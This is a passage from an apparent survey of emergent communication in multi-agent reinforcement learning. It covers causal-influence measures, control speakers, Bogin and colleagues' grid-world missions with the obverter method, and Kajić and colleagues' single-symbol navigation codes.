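CIC = (1/T) Σₜ Σₘ Σₐ pₜ(a, m) log [ pₜ(a, m) / (pₜ(a) pₜ(m)) ]

where pₜ(m) is the probability of message m in situation t, and pₜ(a, m) is that probability multiplied by the probability that the listener takes action a after receiving m. Suppose the listener stands at a fork and two messages are equally likely. If it turns left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, the causal influence is 0.53 bits. If it turns left equally often after both, it is zero. (Lowe and colleagues' published values start at the logarithm of the number of messages, 1.386 for four, so they are not directly comparable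 with values on a scale that starts at zero.)

A measure must compare messages within the same situation. Suppose message A means "red square" and B means "blue square", and each square is on the left in half of all grids and on the right in the other half. Pooled over all grids, both messages lead to left and right turns equally often, so the mutual information between message and turn is zero even though the listener obeys every message. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier score, instantaneous coordination, for pooling in this way.

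The formula can also miss a message's effect on the listener. If the speaker is certain to send a particular message in a given situation, that message has probability 1 and the sum is zero, even if another message would have changed what the listener did. For a consistent speaker, the researcher has to give the alternatives some weight, for example by letting the goal vary while the listener's view stays the same.

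In its basic form, the score covers only the listener's next action. A listener in a corridor may step forward after every message and use what it heard only at the next junction, so the score can miss the message's effect. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the listener's behaviour for longer.

A message can also influence the receiver without being useful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of words. In some of its tests, messages strongly changed the receiver's predictions without improving its answers.

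### Control speakers and scrambled messages

Researchers can also replace the speaker and see how much reward the listener still earns. Hazra and Dixit's gComm includes four such controls.

| Control | What the listener receives | What the reward estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random speaker | Random symbols | Success from the grid alone, with noise to ignore |
| Fixed speaker | The same symbols every time | Success from the grid alone |
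| Perfect speaker | The speaker's input, passed on directly | Success without a learned code |
| Oracle listener | A mark on the target's cell | Success when the listener need not identify the target |

If a learned code scores no higher than the fixed speaker, the messages have not helped, even if they are orderly. If the score is low even with the perfect speaker, the listener is having trouble understanding or carrying out the task. A convenient summary is the "gap closed", which *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) defines as the fraction of the gap between performance without communication and perfect performance that the messages make up. If success is 40% without messages and 70% with them, they close half the gap to 100%. In tasks where the listener must act, the perfect speaker's result may be a fairer upper limit than 100%, because the listener can still push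 an object badly after receiving a perfect message.

The baseline for success without messages must also be chosen carefully. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained a ground vehicle to reach one of four sectors that only its aerial partner could see. Agents trained without messages never succeeded, because they learned to collect only the small rewards available along the way. A hand-written controller without messages succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so the researchers used 24% as their baseline.

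When two robot arms had to move a shared object, they succeeded 94% of the time with a hand-written speaker, 56% with a learned speaker that had the same four symbols, and 49% with no messages. Four symbols were therefore enough for the task, but the agents did not learn to use them well.

Switching off the messages after training can give a misleading picture of whether the listener uses them. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a listener may perform worse with an empty message even if it never used the content of messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate pair of agents without a channel. Another option is to swap in a real message from a different episode, which is a familiar kind of input but has the wrong content.

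The measured effect of a message depends on what it is compared with. In Zhang and Emu's tests on arithmetic problems, messages lowered one model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point compared with no message. But messages from the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so accuracy with the right messages was 5.2 points higher than with the wrong ones. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses a similar swap with single symbols while holding the task state fixed. It cautions that the swap shows a local causal effect, not that the symbol has a meaning people could understand.

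### What a message is about when the listener acts

A listener in an acting task also observes its surroundings, so it may not need the message. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and only one knew where to take it. They succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages, because the second robot could feel where the first was heading. In such a task, finding that messages had almost no causal influence on the listener would not show that the speaker's code was bad.

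The larger difficulty is deciding what the messages mean. In a referential game, the candidates are objects, so the researcher can compare messages with the objects' attributes. In an acting task, a message could name an action, a place or an object, and all three readings may fit the same path. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) gives the example of a speaker that guides a listener to one of 25 tiles. "Go up!" and "Go to tile 9!" can lead to exactly the same path. Over many episodes the two codes differ, because a code for directions needs only four messages and a code for tiles needs 25.

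Correlations alone can't show what a message means, because the possible meanings are themselves correlated. For example, a listener with its target on the left usually turns left. In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) found that their speaker's messages matched both the listener's actions and the target's position. A code can also mix meanings. In Chauhan and Bera's driving task, the messages carried roughly as much information about the goal's sector as about the direction the vehicle had to steer.

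To separate the three readings, a researcher can keep the message fixed and change the grid. If the message names an action, the listener should make the same move from any starting point. If it names a place, the listener should go to the same cell even after the objects have moved. If it names an object, the listener should follow that object to its new cell.

Topographic similarity depends on which meanings the researcher chooses to compare. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), which studies agents that forage together, uses the positions and values of the items, so a perfectly regular code for directions could score low.

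Mul and colleagues checked their interpretation more directly, by sending messages to the listener themselves and counting how often it made the expected move. This tests both whether the listener responds to messages and whether the interpretation is correct, but a random message often conflicts with what the listener observes in the grid. A listener that turns right after a message meaning "turn left" may have decoded the message correctly but acted on its observations instead.

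## Collecting, painting and carrying blocks: why standard training broke down

In 2018, Bogin and colleagues used the same training methods on a referential game and on grid-world tasks, a comparison that can show how much harder it is to develop a code when agents must also act. With policy gradient, the standard method at the time, their agents succeeded 87% of the time in the referential game but only 5% in the hardest grid-world task. A new method that made the speaker more consistent raised success in that task to more than 90%.

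### The grid and its missions

The listener moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with blocks of different colours in random places. Each task combines a mission, a number and a colour, as in "bring two yellow blocks". There are three missions:

- Collect: the listener picks up a block by stepping onto its cell, and declares "stop" when it has the right ones. It fails if it steps onto a block that it should not collect.
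- Paint: the listener collects the blocks, paints them and then declares "stop". The paint action works on the block it collected last.
- Bring: the listener collects the blocks and takes them to a drop zone, the top row of the grid. It fails if it enters the drop zone too early.

The speaker sees a picture of the starting grid and another of the goal. It sends a single message, before the listener's first move, so this message has to convey the mission, the number and the colour. The listener sees the message, the current grid and the blocks it has collected so far. It has six actions: four moves, paint and stop.

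The speaker earns 1 if the listener completes the task and 0 otherwise. The listener also earns 1 for success, but loses 0.1 for each ordinary step and gains 0.1 for each step that collects a block. If it completes a task in eight actions, two of which collect blocks, its total is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If it fails after a similar attempt, its total is −0.3. The attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time, so a listener that has to guess among many tasks would earn more by stopping at once.

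Both agents first learned to do the tasks alone, while they could see the grid and the goal. When they began to communicate, the listener could no longer see the goal and had to learn from scratch what the messages meant. The listener already knew how to collect, paint and carry blocks, so the experiment mostly tests whether the agents can develop a code. It doesn't show whether they could learn to act and communicate at the same time.

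### Why policy gradient fails

Bogin and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method. It works like REINFORCE, except that the baseline is the return predicted for the current situation instead of a running average. Each agent learns a critic, which makes this prediction, alongside its policy.

Training is difficult at first because an untrained speaker chooses its messages almost at random. With 15 symbols and up to 20 symbols per message, it has about 3.6 × 10²³ possible messages to choose from, so the listener may receive a completely different message each time the task is "collect one red block." To learn what a message means, the listener needs to receive it, or a similar one, repeatedly for the same task.

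The listener's moves are partly random at first, and one wrong step can end the episode. This adds to the noisy reward and changing partner described in the introduction. A referential game has these problems too, but its listener makes only one choice and the reward comes immediately.

Requiring the listener to act did not by itself prevent a code from developing. When the listener only had to collect one block in one of three colours, policy gradient succeeded 94% of the time, more often than in the referential game. With eight colours it succeeded 79% of the time. Success fell to 20% when the number of blocks also varied from one to three. The messages then had to convey a number as well as a colour, and the listener's path was longer, but the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

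The 87% and 5% should also be compared with care, because the two tasks are not equally easy to guess. The referential game comes from *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018). Each agent sees a picture of one object, and the listener must say whether both pictures show the same kind of object. About a quarter of the pairs in Choi and colleagues' training data match, so a listener that always answers "different" is right 74% of the time. If Bogin and colleagues tested their agents on the same mix, policy gradient's 87% is only halfway between 74% and a perfect score.

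In the hardest acting task, policy gradient succeeded 5% of the time, which is close to chance. The task has 27 combinations of mission, number and colour, so a listener that picked one at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed about 4% of the time if all 27 were equally likely. Policy gradient did better in the referential game, but it was not close to perfect there either.

### The obverter: choosing messages that the speaker would understand

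Bogin and colleagues' new method builds on an idea from research on the evolution of language. *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication* (1997), by Michael Oliphant and John Batali, examined how a newcomer should learn to signal by observing a population. The best strategy is to send the signal that its members are most likely to interpret correctly. If all newcomers do this, the population's signals become steadily better coordinated.

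A speaker usually can't see how its listener would interpret a signal, so in the obverter method it sends the message that it would itself understand best if it were listening. In 1998, Batali applied this method to a group of 20 small neural networks, which had to communicate 100 meanings, each made up of a subject and a predicate, using the letters a to d. As Choi and colleagues recount, the networks ended up with messages such as *cda* for "one is tired", *cdc* for "you are tired" and *cdb* for "all are tired", where *cd* seems to mean "tired".

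Choi and colleagues adapted the method to pictures of objects in eight colours and five shapes. The speaker tries each of five letters as the first symbol and computes how confident it would be, as a listener, that the message described its own picture. It keeps the best letter, chooses each later letter the same way, and stops when its confidence passes 95% or the message has 20 letters. The listener then answers and learns from the correct answer. Only the listener's weights change, but the agents swap roles and each uses the same network for speaking and listening, so what an agent learns as a listener changes how it later speaks.

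At first the agents named only the colour. This was enough for 90% accuracy when the program paired objects at random, because a code for colour fails only when the two objects have the same colour but different shapes. Choi and colleagues therefore chose 20% of the pairs to be of this kind. By the calculation above, a colour-only code would then be right about 78% of the time.

The agents later developed a fairly regular code in which the first part of a message indicated the shape and the second part the colour. A red box was *aaaac* or *aaaae*, a red cylinder *aaac* or *aaae*, and a red sphere *aac* or *aae*. The code had flaws. For example, the agents used the same messages for a blue box and a cyan cylinder.

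In another run, Choi and colleagues held back five combinations of colour and shape. When both agents saw the same held-back object, the listener correctly answered "same" in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the object, with ten trials for each. When one agent saw a held-back object and the other went through all 40 kinds, accuracy was 90% to 97%. The second result would mean little alone, because always answering "different" would be right 97.5% of the time. Together, they show that the listener could usually tell when a new object matched the message.

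Other researchers have found the method less dependable. In *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer*, Korbak, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) ran their own version ten times on objects with five colours and five shapes. The listener correctly named both attributes of new combinations 24% of the time on average, compared with 2% for an ordinary pair of agents, but the standard deviation between runs was 23 percentage points. Their template transfer method, which first trained a listener with two separate speakers, one for colour and one for shape, reached 48%.

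The obverter also does not fit most acting tasks. Choi and colleagues explain that it requires both agents to have the same architecture and perform the same task, because the speaker must simulate what the listener will do. On Bogin and colleagues' grid, the listener's network outputs probabilities for its next move rather than a score for how well a message fits a goal. There is also no correct answer to learn from after each move. Bogin and colleagues could therefore test the original obverter only on the referential game, where it scored 98% to 99%.

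### A speaker that learns from delayed reward

In the replacement, the context-consistent obverter, the speaker still rates possible messages by how it would interpret them itself. But the speaker is trained on the listener's eventual success or failure, and the two agents can have different architectures. The listener learns by policy gradient, as before.

1. It turns the grid and the goal into a list of numbers, h_g, which represents a point in a space. The network learned to do this during pre-training, and this part no longer changes.
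2. It turns a possible message, together with the grid, into another point in the same space, h_u.
3. It scores the message by the negative of the distance between the two points, Ψ = −‖h_g − h_u‖. The best possible score is 0, when the points coincide.
4. It builds the message one symbol at a time. It scores every symbol as a possible beginning, keeps the best one, and then scores every way to continue. It stops when no added symbol brings the message closer to the goal, or when it reaches the maximum length.
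5. After the episode, it compares its reward with what its critic predicted. If the reward was higher, it moves the message's point closer to the goal's point. If the reward was lower, it moves the point farther away.

The fourth step is called greedy decoding. With 15 symbols and a maximum length of 20, the speaker computes at most 319 scores, but it may miss a better message that starts with a lower-scoring symbol.

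The update in the fifth step increases the sum

Σ α A Ψ(grid, goal, û)

where A is the reward minus the prediction, and the sum runs over all beginnings û of the message, including the full message. For the message 6, 2 these are 6 and 6, 2. The speaker needs to place the beginnings well because it chooses its first symbol before it has considered the second.

The factor α is 1 when A is positive and ½ otherwise, so successes count for more than failures. Suppose a message succeeds half the time and the critic predicts 0.5. A success then pulls the message towards the goal with weight 0.5, and a failure pushes it away with weight 0.25. On average the message moves closer to the goal, even though it has done no better than expected. If successes and failures counted equally, the pull and push would cancel out. The unequal weighting helps the speaker keep using a message long enough for the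 listener to learn it.

The arrangement of the points also makes the speaker consistent before it has learned anything. Similar situations have nearby points, and the speaker always sends the best-scoring message it finds instead of drawing one at random, so similar situations tend to get the same message. Reward can still change which message the speaker sends.

The 2023 review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* describes the obverter as a rudimentary form of social reasoning, in which an agent uses its own abilities as a model of another's, and includes Bogin and colleagues' work in this tradition. The description fits the original obverter better than their method, in which the speaker learns from reward which messages belong near which goals, without simulating the listener's actions. The gComm experiments, described later, use another remedy, giving the agents intrinsic rewards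 for communicating.

### Consistency is not enough

The researchers compared the new method with several alternatives. In one, they made a policy-gradient speaker less random by dividing the scores that determine its probabilities by 0.3, which turns a 60–40 preference between two symbols into about 79–21. In another, a fixed speaker received the task directly and sent a sequence of symbols that had been assigned to it arbitrarily. Each task had its own sequence, which never changed, but similar tasks such as "bring two red" and "bring three red" could have entirely different sequences. The new method had two versions, one that takes the order of symbols into account and one that ignores it.

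| Task | Combinations | Policy gradient | Less random policy gradient | Fixed random speaker | New method, with order | New method, without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential game | 40 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Collect one block, 3 colours | 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect one block, 8 colours | 8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect 1 to 3 blocks, 8 colours | 24 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
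| Collect or paint 1 to 3 blocks, 3 colours | 18 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| All three missions, 1 to 3 blocks, 3 colours | 27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With one mission, consistent messages account for nearly all of the improvement. When the task was to collect one to three blocks in eight colours, the listener succeeded 96% of the time with the fixed random speaker and 20% with the policy-gradient speaker. The listener learned in the same way in both cases. It could evidently learn 24 arbitrary messages from reward if they didn't change.

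With more missions, a consistent code was no longer enough. The fixed random speaker dropped to 51% with two missions and 31% with three. The number of messages can't be the main reason, because the task with two missions has only 18 combinations, fewer than the 24 the listener had nearly mastered. The listener now also had to learn different sequences of actions for different missions, and because the code was arbitrary, what it learned about one message didn't help it with another. Bogin and colleagues note that a larger network with more training would probably memorize the random code, so the drop reflects a limit on how fast such a listener learns.

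The new method did much better on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate several possible reasons. Its speaker may give similar tasks similar messages, which would be easier to learn. It can also abandon messages that the listener keeps misinterpreting, whereas the fixed speaker never changes its messages. And unlike the fixed speaker, which receives only the task, it sees the grid, so its messages could in principle include hints about the blocks' positions.

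The speaker has to learn for the new method to work well: when the researchers left it untrained, success fell to 11% with three missions. They also tested whether freezing the pre-trained part of the speaker could explain the improvement by itself, but a policy-gradient speaker with the same restriction succeeded only 7% of the time.

The table gives a single success rate for each method and task, with no measure of how much it varied between training runs. The gap between 5% and more than 90% is too large for this to matter much, but small differences, such as the one between the two versions of the new method, may be due to chance. The agents were tested on new grids but familiar tasks, so the high scores don't show that the listener could understand "bring three blue" if that combination had never come up in training.

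### What the symbols stood for

Bogin and colleagues examined the codes using context independence, their score for how closely each concept is tied to one symbol. For this they gave the agents smaller vocabularies, in some tests with only two more symbols than concepts. On the task of collecting one to three blocks in three colours, the version of the new method that ignores order scored 0.60. Its most common messages were as follows:

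| Colour | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 6, 2 | 6, 1 | 6, 7 |
| Yellow | 3, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 7 |
| Red | 2 | 1, 5 | 7, 5 |

Symbol 6 means blue and 3 means yellow, while 2, 1 and 7 mean one, two and three. Red is 5 in two messages, but "one red" is just 2, so the listener has to infer the colour from the lack of a colour symbol. The number symbol comes second for blue and yellow but first for red, which makes no difference to a listener that ignores order. The context-independence score also includes less common messages that the table leaves out.

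The version that takes order into account scored only 0.21 for context independence on this task, barely above the fixed random code's 0.18. Yet in the hardest task it was almost three times as successful as the fixed random speaker, so context independence doesn't seem to capture what made its messages easier to learn. Policy gradient shows even more clearly that agents can succeed without context-independent messages. When agents had to collect one block in one of eight colours, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.27 and 0.50 for the two versions of the new method. Bogin and colleagues suggest that this may be because its messages were much longer.

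The researchers had expected that training on several missions would make the symbols for colours and numbers less dependent on context, since a symbol for red would be useful for collecting, painting and carrying. To test this, they kept the vocabulary at 11 symbols and scored only the colours and numbers.

| Missions | With order | Without order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
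| 3 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The scores did not rise consistently as missions were added. The first row also shows how sensitive the measure is, since the version without order scored 0.32 with 11 symbols but had scored 0.60 on the same task with 8. Differences between training runs could easily hide an effect of extra missions, so the result doesn't show the expected benefit, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

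### Policy gradient in later grid worlds

Policy gradient works in some acting tasks. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, argue that established reinforcement-learning methods are sufficient in another grid world, BabyAI, if the environment provides the right incentives. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained pairs of agents from scratch with a newer policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimization. In one of their tasks, also on a 5-by-5 grid, each agent sees the value of only one of two items, and both agents must pick up the more valuable item at the same time. The agents succeeded more than 95% of the time.

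This task requires much less of each message. The agents choose among only four symbols, so the same symbol comes up often even when they choose at random. They also send a new symbol at every step, so a later message can get the information across if the first one fails, whereas Bogin and colleagues' speaker has one chance to describe the whole task.

Agents may fail to make good use of even a small channel. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* used advantage actor-critic to train two agents that had to reach different goals on a 6 by 6 grid and could each send one bit per step. When both agents could see everything, and so had little left to communicate, they succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% when the researchers replaced all messages with 0. But even when each agent could see only nearby cells, replacing the messages lowered the success rate only from 31.9% to 30.3%.

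Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents also had a weakness that the original obverter is designed to prevent. An agent could coordinate with its training partner but not with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. The researchers addressed this by sometimes pairing agents with themselves during training. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* uses a similar method in a referential game, where the listener also learns after each round to choose the symbol that the speaker has just used. Both approaches connect speaking with listening, as the obverter does, but still let the speaker learn from reward.

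## One symbol to reach a hidden goal

Agents can develop a code with simpler training methods if the message is a single symbol and the listener only has to walk. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, turned the referential game into such a task. The speaker knows which cell of a grid holds the goal, and the listener has to get there. The speaker sends its symbol before the listener's first step and sends nothing after that. In some later experiments, the speaker can send new messages during the walk.

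The grid has 5 by 5 cells and comes in five layouts. Empty room has no walls, Two room and Four room have walls that divide the grid into rooms, Pong has a corridor on either side of the centre, and Flower has several equal areas arranged symmetrically. The listener always starts in the centre, and the program places the goal at random in one of the other free cells. Each pair of agents trains on only one layout, so the listener can learn from experience where the walls are.

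### How the agents learn

Both agents estimate how much reward each option will bring, rather than using policy gradient. They usually take the option with the highest estimate, but with a small probability (1% to 15%) they pick at random.

The speaker faces a contextual bandit problem because it makes one choice per episode. It estimates a value Q(g, m) for each goal g and message m, and training reduces the squared error (R − Q(g, m))², where R is 1 if the listener reached the goal and 0 otherwise. Q(g, m) therefore approaches the message's success rate for that goal.

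The listener observes its own position and the message, which stays visible throughout the episode. It learns by Q-learning, which bases the value of a move on the value of the best move that can follow it. If the listener observes o, makes move a and then observes o′, training shifts Q(o, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′)

where r is the reward for that step. Suppose γ is 0.8 and a message always refers to the same goal. The value of the last step before the goal rises towards 1, then the value of the step before it rises towards 0.8, and the one before that towards 0.64. What the listener learns about the goal spreads backwards along the route.

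To encourage short routes, the program can end the episode at random. It does so with probability 1 − γ at each of the listener's steps after the first, so a listener that takes a shortest path to a goal d steps away reaches it with probability γ^(d − 1). With γ = 0.8, that probability is 80% for a two-step route and 51% for a four-step route. The listener's learning rule also discounts late rewards, but the speaker's doesn't, so the speaker prefers messages that lead to short routes only because long routes are more likely to fail.

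This task is easier to start learning than the block-collecting missions, where a wrong step could end the episode. A listener that ignores the message can still walk through every cell in a spiral and sometimes find the goal. The agents therefore earn reward before they have a code, and the speaker can exploit any small tendency of the listener to respond differently to different symbols.

### Eight routes for 24 goals

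Empty room has 24 possible goals. If the listener had to pick the right cell in a single choice, as in a referential game, the speaker would need 24 messages, or log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. With only eight messages, the listener could be right at most a third of the time.

A listener that walks needs only eight messages, because it passes through several cells on the way to a distant one. For example, the following eight routes together reach every goal by a shortest path.

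| Message | Route from the centre |
|---|---|
| A | right, right, up, up |
| B | up, right, up |
| C | up, up, left, left |
| D | left, up, left |
| E | left, left, down, down |
| F | down, left, down |
| G | down, down, right, right |
| H | right, down, right |

The speaker can then use this map to choose its message:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
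| **Row 1** | C | C | C | B | A |
| **Row 2** | D | D | B | B | A |
| **Row 3** | E | D | start | H | A |
| **Row 4** | E | F | F | H | H |
| **Row 5** | E | F | G | G | G |

At least eight routes are needed, because eight cells are exactly two steps from the centre and a shortest path can pass through only one of them.

Each message in this code covers three goals, so it carries 3 bits and omits log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The listener doesn't need the missing information, because it can follow the route until it steps on the goal and the episode ends. A symbol can mean "go right twice, then up" without identifying any one cell or object.

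When Kajić and colleagues gave the speaker nine messages, it mostly used one symbol for all goals along the same shortest path. In some layouts, it also used a few symbols for single cells.

The speaker receives the goal as a list of 0s and 1s with a single 1, so the lists for two adjacent cells differ as much as the lists for two opposite corners. Neighbouring goals come to share a symbol because the listener can reach both on the same walk.

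### Four messages and a search

With only four messages, each symbol has to cover about six goals. In Empty room, the speaker divided the grid into four equal regions, and the listener learned to visit each cell once in the region that the symbol indicated. For example, the moves right, right, up, left, up, right cover a block two cells wide and three cells high.

Such a sweep is the best the agents can do with four messages. The four routes together can reach at most four new cells per step, so they need at least six steps to cover 24 goals. The same reasoning gives the best possible results for other numbers of messages in Empty room.

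| Messages | Average steps to the goal | Success rate with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 12.5 | 21% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 61% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 24 | 2.5 | 73% |

Even a perfect code can't raise success above 73%, because some episodes end before the listener arrives.

The trained agents followed the same pattern. Kajić and colleagues found that the average return rose roughly in line with the number of messages, then levelled off at eight or nine messages in Empty room and Two room. In Pong, where four shortest paths cover all the goals, the return peaked at about four messages and fell with more than five. Each average combines pairs with one speaker and groups with several, so the drop may partly come from the difficulty of coordinating several speakers.

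The listener's lack of memory also limits what it can do with few messages. Its next move depends only on its position and the message, so it can't try one branch of a corridor, come back and then try the other. With three messages in Pong, one symbol meant "left of the centre". The listener entered the left corridor and always turned the same way, so it found goals in the other half only through random moves. A listener that remembered where it had been could search both halves with the same message.

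### Walls and a comparison with one agent

Kajić and colleagues measured how much each layout restricts the listener by counting the shortest paths to all its goals. In Empty room, a cell next to the centre has one shortest path and a corner has six, and the total is 64. The totals are 44 for Flower, 32 for Two room, 22 for Four room and 14 for Pong.

With three or four messages, agents came closer to the best possible return in layouts with fewer paths (correlation 0.42). With more messages, the effect shrank and eventually reversed. The researchers attribute the benefit to walls leaving the listener fewer ways to go, which helps when the message is vague. But walls also take up cells that could hold the goal, so each message has fewer goals to cover. The correlation can't separate these two effects.

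The researchers also trained a single Q-learning agent that could see the goal and walk to it. The communicating agents did about as well, and in every layout except Empty room they often learned faster. This is surprising because they had to develop a code as well as learn the routes. One possible reason is that a small set of messages groups the goals, so the listener has fewer routes to learn. However, the researchers caution that they did not tune the single agent's network thoroughly, and that this seemed to affect its performance more than that of the communicating agents.

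They analysed only the roughly 180,000 experiments that used the best learning rates and exploration rates. The results therefore show what such agents can learn with good settings, but don't measure how reliably they learn with arbitrary ones.

### Does a symbol stand for a place or a route?

To interpret the codes, Kajić and colleagues placed the goal in each cell in turn and recorded the speaker's message. They then gave the listener each message and recorded which way it would move from every cell. They interpreted messages as meaning, for example, "left", "up" or "upper left room".

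These labels mix directions with places, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Because the listener always starts in the centre, "go up and left" and "go to the upper left room" produce the same route. Starting the listener in different cells would distinguish them.

The eight-route code also depends on the fixed start. If the listener could start anywhere in Empty room and the speaker still saw only the goal, one message could cover at most two goals if the agents were always to take a shortest path. If a message covered three, a listener starting at one of them would have to pass through a second on its way to the third. But from that second goal, no shortest path could pass through both of the others. Two adjacent cells can share a message, because from any starting point one of them is a step nearer and lies on a shortest path to the other. The 25 cells would therefore need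 13 messages instead of eight, and each message would refer to a small area rather than a route.

Agents can also develop a spatial code when the listener doesn't move. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a referential game in which the speaker had to describe the relative positions of parts of an observation. The agents reached more than 90% accuracy with a mixture of compositional and non-compositional messages. When the listener does walk, though, one message can cover several targets without any loss of reward.

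### Several speakers with one symbol each

Kajić and colleagues also trained up to five speakers with one listener. Every speaker sees the goal but not the other speakers' symbols. The listener sees every symbol and which speaker sent it. M speakers with N symbols each can produce Nᴹ combinations, so two speakers with two symbols each can send as many different messages as one speaker with four.

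Two speakers often divided the space in different directions. In Pong, one speaker's symbols came to mean "up" and "down", and the other's meant "left" and "right". They coordinated this way although they shared only the reward. The researchers call this a basic form of compositional structure, since each symbol describes one aspect of the location and the two together narrow it down further. The agents' inputs did not present horizontal and vertical position as separate attributes, whereas Li and Bowling's inputs did separate colour and shape.

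But few other codes would work for two speakers. To distinguish four quarters of a grid, each speaker has to split them into two pairs, which can separate upper from lower, left from right, or one diagonal pair from the other. Any two different splits identify the quarter, so if all perfect codes were equally likely, a third of them would combine the upper-lower split with the left-right split. A few clear examples are therefore weak evidence that the agents prefer compositional codes.

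This division of labour doesn't require space either. Barrett (2009), in *The Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games*, gave two senders two symbols each to signal which of four states had occurred. Neither sender saw the other's symbol, and the agents learned with the simple urn method. In about three-quarters of runs, the senders split the four states in two different ways, so that each pair of symbols identified one state. A single sender with four symbols did slightly better. After a million rounds, it had failed in 22% of runs, compared with 27% for the two senders.

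An orderly split among speakers also doesn't show that the listener understands the symbols separately. Freeborn illustrates this with a version of Barrett's game in which one sender signals "dress" or "suit" and the other "red" or "blue". Once the agents have learned the code, the second sender replaces "red" with a new symbol, such as the French "rouge". A receiver that understood the parts would still know whether to expect a dress or a suit, and would lose on average half a bit of information. The conventional receiver loses a full bit because it has learned each pair of symbols as a single unit and hasn't seen the new pairs before.

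In Pong, the equivalent test would replace one speaker's "up" with an unfamiliar symbol and check whether the listener still went left when the other speaker told it to. Kajić and colleagues' listener might pass, since its neural network has separate inputs for each speaker's symbol. But they did not run this test or hold back any combinations of symbols during training to see whether the listener could interpret them later.

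Instead, they took trained groups with five speakers, replaced each speaker's symbol in turn with a random one from its vocabulary, and measured the return over 1,000 episodes. They sorted the five drops in return in each group from largest to smallest and averaged them across groups. The average drop was 88% for the most important speaker and 28% for the least important. Sorting would produce a decline even if the differences were only noise, but noise can't explain such a large gap over so many episodes.

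The largest drop, 88%, suggests that the replacement symbol always differed from the original or changed during the walk. Given the channel capacities in the study, the five speakers must have had two symbols each, so a random replacement would match the original half the time. A single draw per episode could therefore lower the return by at most 50%.

In some groups with very large drops, one speaker divided the whole grid in half. If the listener receives the wrong symbol from this speaker, it may search the wrong half, and without memory or random moves it can keep circling there until the episode ends. Even the least important of the five speakers affected the return considerably, although three speakers with two symbols each can produce the eight messages that Empty room requires.

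The drops show that the listener used the symbols, but not that each symbol had its own meaning. To show that, the researchers would have had to check which part of the location the listener got wrong. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* reports such a test in a task without navigation, where agents watch videos and describe hidden physical properties such as elasticity and friction. Removing one symbol lowered accuracy by about 15% on the property it encoded and by less than 3% on the others. With four speakers, each seeing only some of the frames, the symbols divided up the properties almost perfectly in all 80 runs, compared with 54% of runs with two speakers. A single speaker with as many symbols as the four combined did not show this effect, which supports the idea that having several speakers encourages the division.

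### Spatial codes in work from 2024 to 2026

Training on the listener's success can shift messages from describing a maze towards giving directions. In *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language in social learning agents* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2024), teachers learned to solve mazes on a 4 by 4 grid. Another network compressed each teacher's table of move values into a message of five real numbers, which a student used to find the goal. When this network learned only to reconstruct the table, the wall's position explained 88% of the variance in the messages and the goal's position 13%. When it also learned from the student's success, the figures were 66% and 34%, and the messages separated clearly by whether the student should first go up or right.

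A larger channel doesn't guarantee a more precise code. In Bhardwaj (2025), *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, an observer sends a single message of three symbols to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a 3 by 3 grid. The observer can send 27 messages, three times the number of cells, but the agents learned to distinguish only two regions, which the rescuer then searched. They saved the survivor 65% of the time, compared with 34% for a baseline. When the grid contained an obstacle that the rescuer had to avoid, they succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline. Bhardwaj suggests that chance collisions can undo what the rescuer has learned about a message. Kajić and colleagues' task has no such penalty for a wrong step.

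Other recent work examines messages that agents exchange as they move. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues predicted item positions better than chance from the symbols their foraging agents sent. This shows that the messages carry spatial information, but not whether a symbol stands for a place or a direction. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), agents explore mazes and communicate mostly where their predictions are uncertain. Their messages form clusters that correspond to three-way forks, dead ends and the target, so the messages seem to refer to kinds of places.

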